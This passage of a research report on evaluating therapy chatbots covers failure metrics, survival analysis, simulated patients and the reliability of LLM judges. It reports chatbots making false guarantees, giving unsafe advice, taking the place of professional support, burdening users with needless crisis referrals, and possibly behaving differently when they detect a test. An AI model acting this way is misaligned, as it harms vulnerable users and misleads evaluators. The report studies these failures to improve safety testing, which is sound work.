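The final value describes how the conversation leaves the user. It catches the late rise but misses the dangerous stretch in the recovery. The slope also catches the late rise, and suggests that an eleventh turn might have been worse still. But the slope is negative for the recovery, which makes it look like steady improvement. A conversation that scored 1, 1, 1, 5, 7, 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 would have a mean of 3 and a slope of 0, just like the steady one. An evaluator therefore also needs to look at the shape of the trajectory, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did when they sorted trajectories into four types.

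### Five more quantities

Some failures depend on when something happened or how the user reacted, which the danger scores alone don't capture.

| Quantity | Formula | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | *D* = *r* − *c* | *c* is the first turn with a sufficient cue, *r* the first turn with an adequate response |
| Persistence after refusal | *P* = number of refusals in a row after which the chatbot still recommends outside help | |
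| Change from baseline | Δ = *x* − *b* | *x* is the patient's score now, *b* the score at the start |
| Recovery | *R* = (peak − final value) / (peak − *b*) | 1 means complete recovery, 0 means none |
| Time to first failure | *T* = first turn on which the score reaches *k* | *k* is the cutoff for a failure |

**Delay** is the number of turns between the first sufficient cue and the chatbot's question about suicide. If Owen's request to rehome his dog by Friday is that cue and the chatbot asks two turns later, the delay is 2. If the chatbot never asks, the evaluator knows only that the delay is longer than the rest of the conversation. Leaving such cases out of the average would make the chatbot look faster than it is.

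*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) collects the labels this calculation needs. On each turn, its judge rates the user's risk on a five-level scale from none to suicidal action. It separately records whether the chatbot recognized, partly recognized or missed the risk.

It is hard to decide when the cue became sufficient. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, psychologists marked the turn on which risk first appeared. Among the 426 conversations where at least two of them saw a risk, they chose the same turn in 61.3% and turns more than one apart in 25.4%. A one-turn delay may therefore reflect only disagreement between raters. The study's detection system was at least two turns late in 20.8% of the risky conversations and, judging by the study's figures, missed the risk altogether in another 8%.

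An evaluation should measure **persistence**, meaning how long a chatbot keeps recommending outside help after the user declines it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured this for 17 current chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In each of 2,550 conversations, a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended outside help at first, but Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one persisted less.

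The script stopped at ten refusals, and in 27.4% of conversations the chatbot was still recommending help at that point, so the highest averages are underestimates. Persistence also depended little on the danger. Chatbots kept recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals when users stated an intention to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead.

High persistence doesn't guarantee good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which had persisted for an average of 8.17 refusals, asked in 90.7%. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was keeping the user from getting it in only 2.0% of them. An evaluator should therefore record whether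 a chatbot asks about safety and the reasons for refusal, as well as how long it persists, especially since Nepal and colleagues consider it unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

An evaluation should measure each patient's change from baseline against that of a comparison group. Suppose a patient's hopelessness rises from 2 to 4 during a session. If similar patients rise by 0.5 on average after a neutral conversation, the chatbot accounts for about 1.5 of the 2-point rise. Without the comparison group, the evaluator would blame the chatbot for changes that would have happened anyway.

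**Recovery.** In the table of three conversations, *R* is 1 for the recovery and 0 for the late rise. A conversation that climbed from 1 to 8 and ended at 5 would score 3/7, or 0.43. But a recovery in the transcript may come too late for the user. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested chatbots with users who said they intended to treat themselves. In 4,000 three-turn conversations, 26.4% of replies were unsafe on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations. About a quarter of these ended with a reply that the judge did not rate unsafe, after the user had already received dangerous advice.

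### Time to first failure

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how long chatbots went before their first boundary failure. They tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3, all since superseded, in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies.

Each patient applied pressure in one of two ways. The scripted patient spent six turns building rapport and six making small requests, then applied open pressure, whatever the chatbot replied. The adaptive patient read each reply and pressed harder wherever the chatbot had begun to give way. In one profile, a newly sober father who distrusts the health system wants the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to strict, confidential nightly check-ins, which counted as a failure because the chatbot was taking the place of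 professional support.

The chatbots failed about equally often under pressure from scripted patients (87.3% of conversations) and adaptive ones (88%). But the first failure came sooner with adaptive patients, on turn 4.64 on average, compared with turn 9.21 with scripted ones. Around half of all failures were guarantees, such as assuring patients that they would definitely be fine.

The adaptive patients evidently found weaknesses sooner. However, the scripted patients were still building rapport on turn 6, so their later average is partly due to the timetable the researchers gave them and doesn't show that a chatbot's boundaries take nine turns to wear down.

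Cheng and colleagues ended each conversation at the first failure, so they couldn't measure recovery. They recorded conversations that reached turn 20 without a failure as "non-violations" and left them out of the average times, which affects the comparison between chatbots. The last column below includes them, counting each as 20 turns.

| Chatbot, with scripted patients | Conversations with a failure | Average first failure, failed conversations only | Average with the others counted as 20 |
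|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 49 of 50 | 9.14 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 of 50 | 9.77 | 11.2 |
| Grok-3 | 39 of 50 | 8.69 | 11.2 |

Grok-3 does as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash when all conversations are counted, including those with no failure. Grok-3 had the most conversations with no failure, and it appears to fail earliest if these are excluded. With all conversations counted, the three chatbots together average 10.6 turns with scripted patients and 6.5 with adaptive ones.

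### Conversations that end without a failure

Counting unfailed conversations as 20 turns works only because all of them ran to turn 20. In most settings, conversations end at different times, and a chatbot that has survived four turns hasn't proved as much as one that has survived fifteen. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study while still alive. They use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which gives the probability *S*(*t*) of getting past time *t* without the event:

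*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all turns up to *t*

Here *n* is the number of conversations still running without a failure just before a turn, and *d* is the number that fail for the first time on that turn. A conversation that ends without a failure, which statisticians call *censored*, counts in *n* only until it ends. In this invented example, an evaluator starts with 20 conversations.

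| Turn | Still running (*n*) | First failures (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | *S*(*t*) | End without failure before the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 3 |

Seven of the 20 conversations failed, so a simple count suggests that 65% are safe. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is lower, at 48%, because it accounts for the ten conversations that ended without failing before turn 8 and so had fewer turns in which to fail. The last step of that estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only four conversations.

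The result also depends on the cutoff for a failure. With a cutoff of 3, the steady conversation fails on turn 1, before either of the others, but with a cutoff of 4 it never fails. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which uses the Kaplan-Meier estimate to test models that handle both text and images, repeated its analysis with different cutoffs and found that its conclusion held. Evaluators of therapy chatbots should also repeat their analyses with different cutoffs.

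The fraction *d*/*n* is called the *hazard*, the chance of failing on this turn after passing all the earlier ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used it to study how long nine models kept their correct answers when users challenged them up to eight times. They argue that an average can't show whether a model changed its answer immediately or kept it for many turns.

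A rising hazard suggests that conversations become more dangerous as they go on, while a constant one means only that longer conversations offer more chances to fail. A falling hazard is harder to interpret because it can occur without any conversation becoming safer. Suppose half of all users have a 20% chance of triggering a failure on each turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The overall hazard falls from 11% on the first turn to about 4% on the eleventh because most of the riskier conversations have already failed.

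### When the user leaves

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that conversations that ended early would have failed as often as the others. That is reasonable if the tester ran out of time, but not if users left because the chatbot had upset them. In that case, dropout is a *competing event*, which prevents the evaluator from observing the failure. In Steenstra and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agent designed to be harmful had the fewest total adverse outcomes because all its patients left after one session.

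Suppose 100 people start therapy with a chatbot. In the first session, 10 experience a failure and another 40 quit. In the second, 5 of the remaining 50 experience a failure and 20 quit. An evaluator who treats the dropouts as censored gets a failure rate of 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). This estimates the rate if nobody had quit, assuming the people who left were like those who stayed.

The share of people who actually experienced a failure is the *cumulative incidence*:

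*F*(*t*) = sum of *S*(*u* − 1) × *d*/*n* over all sessions *u* up to *t*

Here *S*(*u* − 1) is the share of people who reached session *u* with neither a failure nor a dropout. In the example, *F* is 1 × 10/100 + 0.5 × 5/50, or 15%. A chatbot could lower *F* by driving people away, so the evaluator also has to report that 60% quit.

Many people leave treatment of any kind early. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the most common number of therapy sessions attended was one. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) cites evidence that as few as 3% of users of some digital mental health tools are still active after 30 days. Some people who leave have got what they needed, so an evaluator should ask a simulated patient why it is leaving.

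The tester's settings can also determine when simulated users leave. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a general test of how well models follow instructions, gives its simulated user limited patience. The user had left half of its conversations with the best models by about turn 15, and half of those with the other models by about turn 10. A more patient user would have stayed longer with all of them.

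### Repeated runs and worst cases

A chatbot can reply well to a message once and badly the next time, so one run per scenario isn't enough. Nepal and colleagues ran each of their 15 opening messages ten times with every chatbot. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper confidence limit), or 3% for 100 runs. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies this rule to missed risks in a random sample of 600 real conversations, which gives a limit of 0.5%. Repeating one scenario 600 times would give the same limit, but only for that scenario.

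Evaluators can summarize repeated runs by the share of runs that fail (the average case) or by the share of scenarios in which at least one run fails (the worst case). The worst-case figure can be much higher, as it was in Mock and colleagues' study, which counted a scenario as failed if any run failed.

A search for failures, like the one in *TherapyProbe*, chooses what the user does next in order to expose them. Developers can use such a search to find what to fix, but only an average over realistic users can estimate how many people would be affected. Cheng and colleagues' 88% is closer to a worst case, since they instructed their patients to seek out weaknesses.

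An average can also hide failures in the most dangerous situations. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, the open model Qwen 3.5 122B scored 0.78 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness in routine scenarios and 0.33 when the patient was at imminent risk. Only 6 of the 250 scenarios involved imminent risk, so leaving them out would raise the model's overall average by just 0.01. Six scenarios are too few to measure performance in emergencies reliably. A better test would include many more and report their results separately.

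### The cost of overreaction

A chatbot could respond to every emergency without delay by recommending a crisis line in every reply, but this might drive users away or teach them to keep quiet.

Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Most found that safety messages disrupted the conversation, and some felt rejected when they most needed support. One man began to avoid subjects that had triggered a warning, so an overcautious chatbot can make later dangers harder to detect.

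In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about refusals, which they define to include redirecting users to other help, and then interviewed 16 of them. One user felt he was losing a friend, and another switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. A third was afraid to call 988 because the police might come to her door. The professionals generally still favored referral because they considered a chatbot's own crisis support too unpredictable, but one said that giving only a phone number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up" on the user.

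The damage may be partly temporary. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), participants rated the short-term effect of refusals at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. A test that relies on how users feel right after a referral could overstate the harm.

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, and 52.8% had never tried a helpline. They also cite research in which helplines reduced callers' immediate risk, but few people called after seeing a number out of context. A chatbot that fails to refer someone can leave them in danger, yet many of the referrals it does make probably have no effect.

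These studies are small, and their participants were not a random sample of users. Tang and colleagues also drew most of their survey scenarios from complaints posted online. There is good evidence that overreaction upsets some users, but little evidence of how much harm follows. None of the three studies measured how many people stop seeking help because of a needless referral. Nepal and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this either, because its scripted user never left, however often a chatbot repeated its referral.

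A chatbot can be cautious and still provide good care. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, judges flagged 274 cases in which a model inserted crisis resources into a therapy exercise that didn't call for them. Only 2 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also gave the most appropriate replies to patients at imminent risk.

### Scoring both errors

To detect overreaction, a test must include users who are not in danger. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, VERA-MH gives each simulated user one of four levels of suicide risk, including none. Anthropic divides the requests in its single-turn tests on suicide and self-harm into concerning, benign and ambiguous ones.

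Evaluators should report the two errors separately because a chatbot can improve on one while getting worse on the other, and a combined score could hide the decline. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both since superseded, records very few refusals of harmless requests but some decline in how the models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm.

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, psychologists rated whether each response to a risk escalated appropriately, too little, too much or not at all. The study compared chatbots with and without a safety system that detects risk and guides the reply. With GPT-5-chat, since superseded, the system raised the estimated share of appropriate responses from 63% to 89%, while the share that escalated too much changed little, from 4% to 5%.

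However, the psychologists rated only conversations that contained a risk, so the study didn't measure how the system affected safe ones. The system's detector caught 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. If 20 of a service's 1,000 conversations involved a risk, the detector would catch about 18 of them at those rates and also flag 147 of the 980 safe ones, or about eight false alarms for every risky conversation it caught. In the study, two thirds of the conversations were risky, so false alarms made up a much smaller share of the flags.

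Researchers who detect depression from social media posts have combined both errors with delay in one score. The Early Risk Detection Error, which *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes, assigns a cost to each decision:

- 1 for missing someone who is depressed
- 0.129 for a false alarm
- 1 − 1/(1 + *e*^(*k* − *o*)) for a correct detection after *k* posts, where *o* is a deadline

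With a deadline of five posts, the penalty for a correct detection is 0.12 after three posts, 0.50 after five and 0.95 after eight. An evaluator of chatbots could count turns after a sufficient cue instead of posts. The penalty for a false alarm is difficult to choose. The value of 0.129 makes one missed case count as much as almost eight false alarms, but it comes from the proportion of depressed people in the data, not from evidence about harm. An evaluator who uses such a score should show whether the ranking of chatbots changes when this penalty is higher or lower.

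A test also needs to give credit for responses between ignoring a cue and sending the user elsewhere. Users in Tang and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before it refused, and one professional suggested letting the user choose between 988 and a text line. If Owen's chatbot asks what is happening on Friday and he says he is moving abroad, the question has barely inconvenienced him, but if he says he plans to kill himself, his answer shows that he needs help right away.

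## Can simulated patients and automated judges be trusted?

Suppose a chatbot handles a suicidal user badly in 30 of 100 simulated conversations. That result predicts harm to real people only if the simulated patients behave like real users, the LLM judge recognizes bad care about as well as a clinician does, the criteria describe good care, and the system tested is the one people use. Even a perfect judge is little help if the simulated patients confess things that real people would hide.

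*VERA-MH* is a good test case because its developers have published checks on both its simulated patients and its automated judge. They work at Spring Health, a mental health care company, and limited the evaluation to suicide risk.

### How VERA-MH works

The evaluation has three steps:

1. **Simulate.** A language model plays a person described in one of 100 profiles. Clinicians chose the mix: 30% at high risk of suicide, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at none. Each profile also covers matters such as age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly the person talks. The developers recommend two conversations per profile, each with up to 30 turns.
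2. **Judge.** A second model reads the whole conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Each question asks about one specific failure. Within each of five dimensions, the most serious failures come first. The first "yes" sets the rating for that dimension, and the judge goes on to the next.
3. **Rate.** The system reports what share of conversations received each rating on each dimension. It doesn't combine these into a single score.

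| Dimension | Best practice | High potential for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Notices statements that suggest suicide risk, without false alarms | Misses or ignores them |
| Confirms risk | Asks at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts | Doesn't ask, or asks in a way that invites a "no" |
| Guides to human care | Gives specific crisis resources and helps with obstacles to using them | Gives none when they are needed, or tries to replace human support |
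| Supportive conversation | Validates the user's experience without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Blames, minimizes or over-validates |
| Follows AI boundaries | Reminds the user of the limits of AI | Encourages reliance on AI over people, or gives harmful content |

A middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm", covers faults such as robotic replies and needless safety questions. The judge marks a dimension "not relevant" when the user shows no sign of risk.

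If Owen's chatbot asked him about suicide, heard that he planned to act on Friday and gave him only general encouragement, it would do well on the first two dimensions and badly on the third. The developers could see which question it had failed, but not any lesser faults in the same dimension, because the judge stops at the first failure.

The latest published results are for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, all since superseded.

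### Patients who don't follow their instructions

Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version, with ten profiles instead of 100, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 took turns playing the patients in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Clinicians then read the transcripts and judged how much danger each patient was in and how openly the patient talked about it.

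The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the patient's instructions 71.6% of the time. When they didn't match, the clinicians nearly always saw less risk than the instructions specified. Their estimates of disclosure matched only 36.5% of the time, and random guessing among the three levels would have matched about a third of the time. Most of the mismatched disclosure estimates were off by one level, and they were too high about as often as too low.

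Simulated patients that disclose more than instructed are a serious problem for a test of suicide risk. Someone like Owen, who hints at his plans but never states them, is the hardest kind of user to help. If a patient simulating him announces that he wants to die, the chatbot gets credit for passing a hard case when it faced an easy one. Mock and colleagues guarded against this in their study of teenagers with an automated check that each simulated teenager had followed the assigned level of disclosure.

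Clinicians rated the realism of the VERA-MH patients at an average of 3.43 out of 5 for overall presentation and 2.89 for their way of communicating. The most common complaint was repetition, which the developers have since tried to fix by giving the patients a memory of what they have already said. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians rated the model that played the teenagers "very realistic", the top rating, in 7 of 12 assessments.

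It isn't clear what such ratings measure. The developers point out in *VERA-MH* that clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are often more direct with a chatbot. It would be better to compare simulated messages with what real users write, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for doing so. It covers the emotions users express and what they reveal about their health, relationships, past and plans.

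*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which language models played depressed patients with conversations in which people played the patient. It ran seven models under two existing simulation methods.

| | Human speakers | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Emotionally neutral messages | 30–50% at any point | Almost none after the first turn |
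| Progress through the problem | Over 40% still stuck throughout the first 16 turns | Most begin to move on by about turn 3 |

The simulated patients were also too similar, moving from negative to positive feelings along nearly the same path. Twenty mental health professionals read samples and found the less realistic patients too polished, too self-aware, and too quick to suggest solutions to their own problems.

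A simulated patient who cheers up by the fourth turn regardless of what the chatbot writes will make every chatbot look good. The bias can go the other way too. Steenstra and colleagues' reviewers noticed patients who were supposed to be recovering but still sounded hopeless. Evaluators therefore can't correct for unrealistic patients by assuming that simulations always overstate or always understate harm.

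Stronger models may not make simulated patients more realistic. The best of the 14 combinations of method and model scored 61.8 out of 100 for similarity to the human speakers, and it used Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study. The simulation method mattered more than the model. However, the human speakers were actors and crowd workers, because recordings of real therapy are private. Actors may exaggerate too, so the gap between simulated and real patients could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

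Some checks of simulated patients are much easier to pass. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), a person matched 40 simulated conversations to ten patient profiles and got all 40 right. This check and the questionnaires that Steenstra and colleagues gave their simulated drinkers show that the patients stay in character, but neither shows that the characters are lifelike.

### Measuring agreement

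Researchers check an LLM judge by having clinicians rate the same conversations and then comparing the two sets of ratings. The simplest comparison is the percentage of ratings that match, but this percentage can be misleading when one rating is much more common than the other.

| | Second clinician: harmful | Second clinician: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First clinician: harmful** | 5 | 5 |
| **First clinician: harmless** | 5 | 85 |

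They agree on 90 of the 100. But each labels 90% of the conversations harmless, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. The expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The two clinicians agreed on 90% of the conversations, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.44. They both flagged only 5 of the 15 conversations that either of them found harmful. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

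For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + leftover error)

Suppose one psychiatrist rates three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another rates the same replies 1, 2 and 3. Both rank the replies in the same order. The variance between the replies' average ratings (2, 3 and 4) is 1, the variance between the raters' averages (4 and 2) is 2, and there is no leftover error, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or above is excellent. A low ICC can therefore mean that raters disagree about which replies are better, or only that some raters are stricter than others.

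### How well the judges match clinicians

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, reported an early check of the automated judge against 15 clinicians. They described 75 rated conversations, but the published counts suggest that 75 is the number of individual ratings. At least three clinicians rated each conversation, so there were probably no more than 25 different conversations. The judge's ratings matched a clinician's 41% of the time on how well the chatbot probed for risk and 60% on how supportive it was, with the other three dimensions in between.

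The clinicians matched each other only 43% of the time overall, so these figures are less bad for the judge than they look. The judge's excessive leniency is more worrying. It gave the top rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. Clinicians rated the chatbot's behavior "actively damaging" in 7% of cases, but the judge never did.

The developers then rewrote the rubric, broke it into the short questions described above and trained the raters more thoroughly. For the 2026 validation study, three of six clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations.

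| Who was compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the clinicians' majority | 0.81 |
| Three other models as judges, with the majority | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four judges with each other | 0.78 |
| The same judge, run five times | 0.92 to 0.98 |

Without the correction for chance, the clinicians matched each other in about 83% of comparisons, up from 43% in the early check. The judge's 0.81 measures agreement with the clinicians' majority vote, which is easier to agree with than a single person because it smooths out individual quirks. The score therefore doesn't mean the judge was better than the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without the judge.

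This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric much as those clinicians do. But when most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm, the four judges agreed between 77% and 85% of the time, so they missed roughly one serious failure in five.

Agreement also depended on which chatbot the judge was rating. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, the newest of the three. When the clinicians practiced rating conversations, they had also been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer, more complicated replies. These figures are uncertain because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but they are a reason not to assume that the 0.81 holds for current models.

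All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, as did the researchers, who also own shares in it. Clinicians who share an employer, a training program and a set of policies will probably agree with each other more than clinicians in general do. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with outside raters.

A judge with a broader task did less well. Huang and colleagues built a set of 116 simulated therapy sessions with 993 expert ratings to test judges. Each session has ten turns, five messages from the patient and five from the chatbot. Two practitioners of cognitive behavior therapy, both coauthors, rated the chatbots on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to grade human therapists on 11 skills. They also flagged four kinds of safety failure.

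One fifth of the sessions were rated by both practitioners, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.23 for guiding patients to their own conclusions to 0.72 for pacing. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked sessions in an order that correlated moderately with the practitioners' rankings (0.56 on average). In an older study of human therapists, trained raters using the same scale had a reliability of 0.59. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the rating task itself.

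The practitioners found 26 sessions in which the chatbot failed to address a risk of self-harm or harm to others. The judge caught 21 of these (81%), but it also flagged 31 sessions in which the practitioners saw no such failure, so most of its flags were false. Huang and colleagues accept this because missing a dangerous failure is worse than flagging a safe session. That makes sense when a person will review every flag, but less sense when the flags are used directly to calculate a published failure rate, since the judge wrongly flagged 44% of the sessions without a failure.

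The judge did better on the easier task of distinguishing high-quality sessions from low-quality ones. It scored 133 sessions led by human clinicians, which other researchers had already labeled as high or low quality. The high-quality sessions had an average skill score of 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for the low-quality ones.

### When a majority hides a dispute

Matching the clinicians is useful only if they are right, and they sometimes disagree about what good care is. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the three psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", with an ICC of 0.09. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 replies that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

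The interviews showed why the two psychiatrists' ratings differed. The stricter one gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable. But if a third rater usually sides with the lenient psychiatrist, nearly every reply passes by majority vote, and the results no longer show the stricter one's objection.

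An LLM judge can agree perfectly with the majority of raters when the raters are deeply divided. Suppose five clinicians split three to two over every conversation they rate, with the majority choosing "safe" for half the conversations and "unsafe" for the other half. A judge that always sides with the majority has a kappa of 1. But only four of the ten possible pairs of clinicians agree on any conversation, less than the 50% expected by chance, so the clinicians' kappa with each other is −0.2. Real studies show a milder version of this. In PSI-Bench, Hoang and colleagues found that their ranking of simulated patients matched the majority of five professionals with a kappa of 0.82, while the professionals' agreement with each other was 0.43. The researchers compared only patients who were at least four places apart in the ranking, which made a match more likely.

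The VERA-MH rubric reflects one side of the dispute about boundaries, because it rates a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as "suboptimal". Clinicians trained on this rule can easily agree on whether a reminder appeared, but their agreement doesn't show that reminders help anyone. Jafari and colleagues, who gave their raters a 90-minute training session, doubt that more training would solve the problem. They suspect that long discussion would only teach the raters to conform.

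A sample of three psychiatrists can show that such disputes exist, but not how common they are. Part of the low agreement comes from some psychiatrists being consistently stricter than others, like the two described above, and this wouldn't necessarily change which chatbot ranks first. The psychiatrists disagreed most on the most dangerous topics, but the difference was small. On a five-point scale, the average deviation was 0.60 points for replies about suicide and 0.46 for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

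The account of the strictest psychiatrist also contains a contradiction. Jafari and colleagues call this person's ratings coherent because they were the lowest on quality and the highest on harm, at nearly 5 out of 5. But the paper defines 5 as the best score on every factor. If the psychiatrist used the scale that way, the harm ratings mean that the replies were almost harmless.

Jafari and colleagues recommend that raters state their clinical approach in advance and that researchers keep the ratings from each approach separate. Chatbot evaluations could easily do the same. If one chatbot does best under every approach, the dispute between approaches doesn't affect which chatbot to choose. If the ranking changes with the approach, users and regulators should know which approach produced the published ranking.

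### When one model writes both the patient and the outcome

Some simulations also generate what happens to the patient after the conversation. In Steenstra and colleagues' study, the model that played the patients also generated their relapses and suicides, so the results depend on what that model has learned about how people respond to therapy.

The outcome of a simulated conversation depends on what the model playing the patient has learned about how people react. Suppose a researcher simulates Daniel, who keeps asking a chatbot whether he hit a cyclist, and the chatbot reassures him. If the model playing Daniel has mostly learned that reassurance calms people down, he will feel better and the chatbot will look safe. If the model has learned from research on compulsive reassurance-seeking, he will get worse and the same chatbot will look harmful. Running the simulation a thousand times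 would not make the model's assumptions more accurate. Effects that nobody has written about, such as a new form of dependence on chatbots, may never appear in the simulation.

This circularity affects claims about the patient's state and later life much more than claims about the chatbot's replies. One solution is for researchers, rather than the model, to decide the outcome. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers inserted a mental health crisis into a simulated user's history after 30 sessions. In one condition, the user never mentioned it again, which tested whether the chatbot would accept an unsupported claim of recovery. In another, each later script began by referring back to the crisis. A control group had no crisis. The researchers set the odds of each course themselves and warn readers not to treat them as estimates of how real people fare. This design can test whether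 a chatbot follows up, but not what the follow-up achieves.

Using the same model for several roles causes a related problem. In one of the earliest VERA-MH runs, Belli and colleagues used Claude Opus as the patient, the chatbot and the judge. As the patient, a model may write messages that it handles well as the chatbot, and as the judge it may then rate its own style highly. VERA-MH's developers now advise against letting a model judge itself and suggest pooling the results of several judges.

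The risk grows when developers train a chatbot on a judge's scores. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then had their two practitioners rate sessions from before and after training without knowing which were which. Average skill rose from 0.16 to 0.59 in the judge's scores and from 0.15 to 0.57 in the practitioners' scores, so the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the judge. The judge's ratings showed a larger safety improvement, with failures to address a crisis falling from 60% of sessions to 10%, compared with 50% to 20% in the practitioners' ratings. The practitioners rated only 20 sessions from each stage, so this gap may be due to chance.

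The researchers also trained a version without any penalty for safety failures. Its skill score rose almost as much, to 0.53, but its average rate of safety failures also rose, from 38% before training to 43%.

### When the tested system isn't the one people use

A chatbot might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Messages from simulated patients tend to be long, tidy and explicit, and many are designed to provoke a known failure. A model that detects this pattern might reply more carefully than it would to a tired person who types only a few words. It might also treat the exchange as fiction and play along, which would make it look less safe than it is.

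Agreement statistics can't reveal whether a chatbot behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because the judge and the clinicians would both correctly rate the reply they were shown. The VERA-MH validation study did not test for this. Researchers could compare a chatbot's replies to real and simulated messages about the same problem, or search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. More realistic simulated patients would also help by giving the chatbot fewer clues.

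Even if a chatbot can't detect that it is being tested, the version tested may differ from the consumer product. *VERA-MH* and SAFE-Teen both connect to the underlying models through an API, whereas a consumer app may add hidden instructions, filters, pop-up messages, timers, processes that alert a human, and memories of earlier conversations. VERA-MH scores only the text of the replies, so it ignores pop-ups, timers and alerts. It also treats each conversation as independent, so it can't test how a chatbot uses those memories.

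These additions can greatly change the results. In SAFE-Teen, the single prompt that Mock and colleagues added made every chatbot fail less often. An app with a similar prompt would be safer than the API test suggests, while an app with months of affectionate conversation in its memory might be less safe. Companies also change their models without notice, including the models that play the patients and judge the replies, so a result can be out of date within weeks.

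A published test can lose value as developers adapt to it. Anyone can download the VERA-MH code and profiles. The conversations are new each time, so a developer can't train a chatbot on the exact messages, but it could tune the chatbot to the 100 profiles or report only its best run. The VERA-MH team acknowledges both risks. Independent testers could reduce them by also using unpublished profiles.

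### The case for simulation

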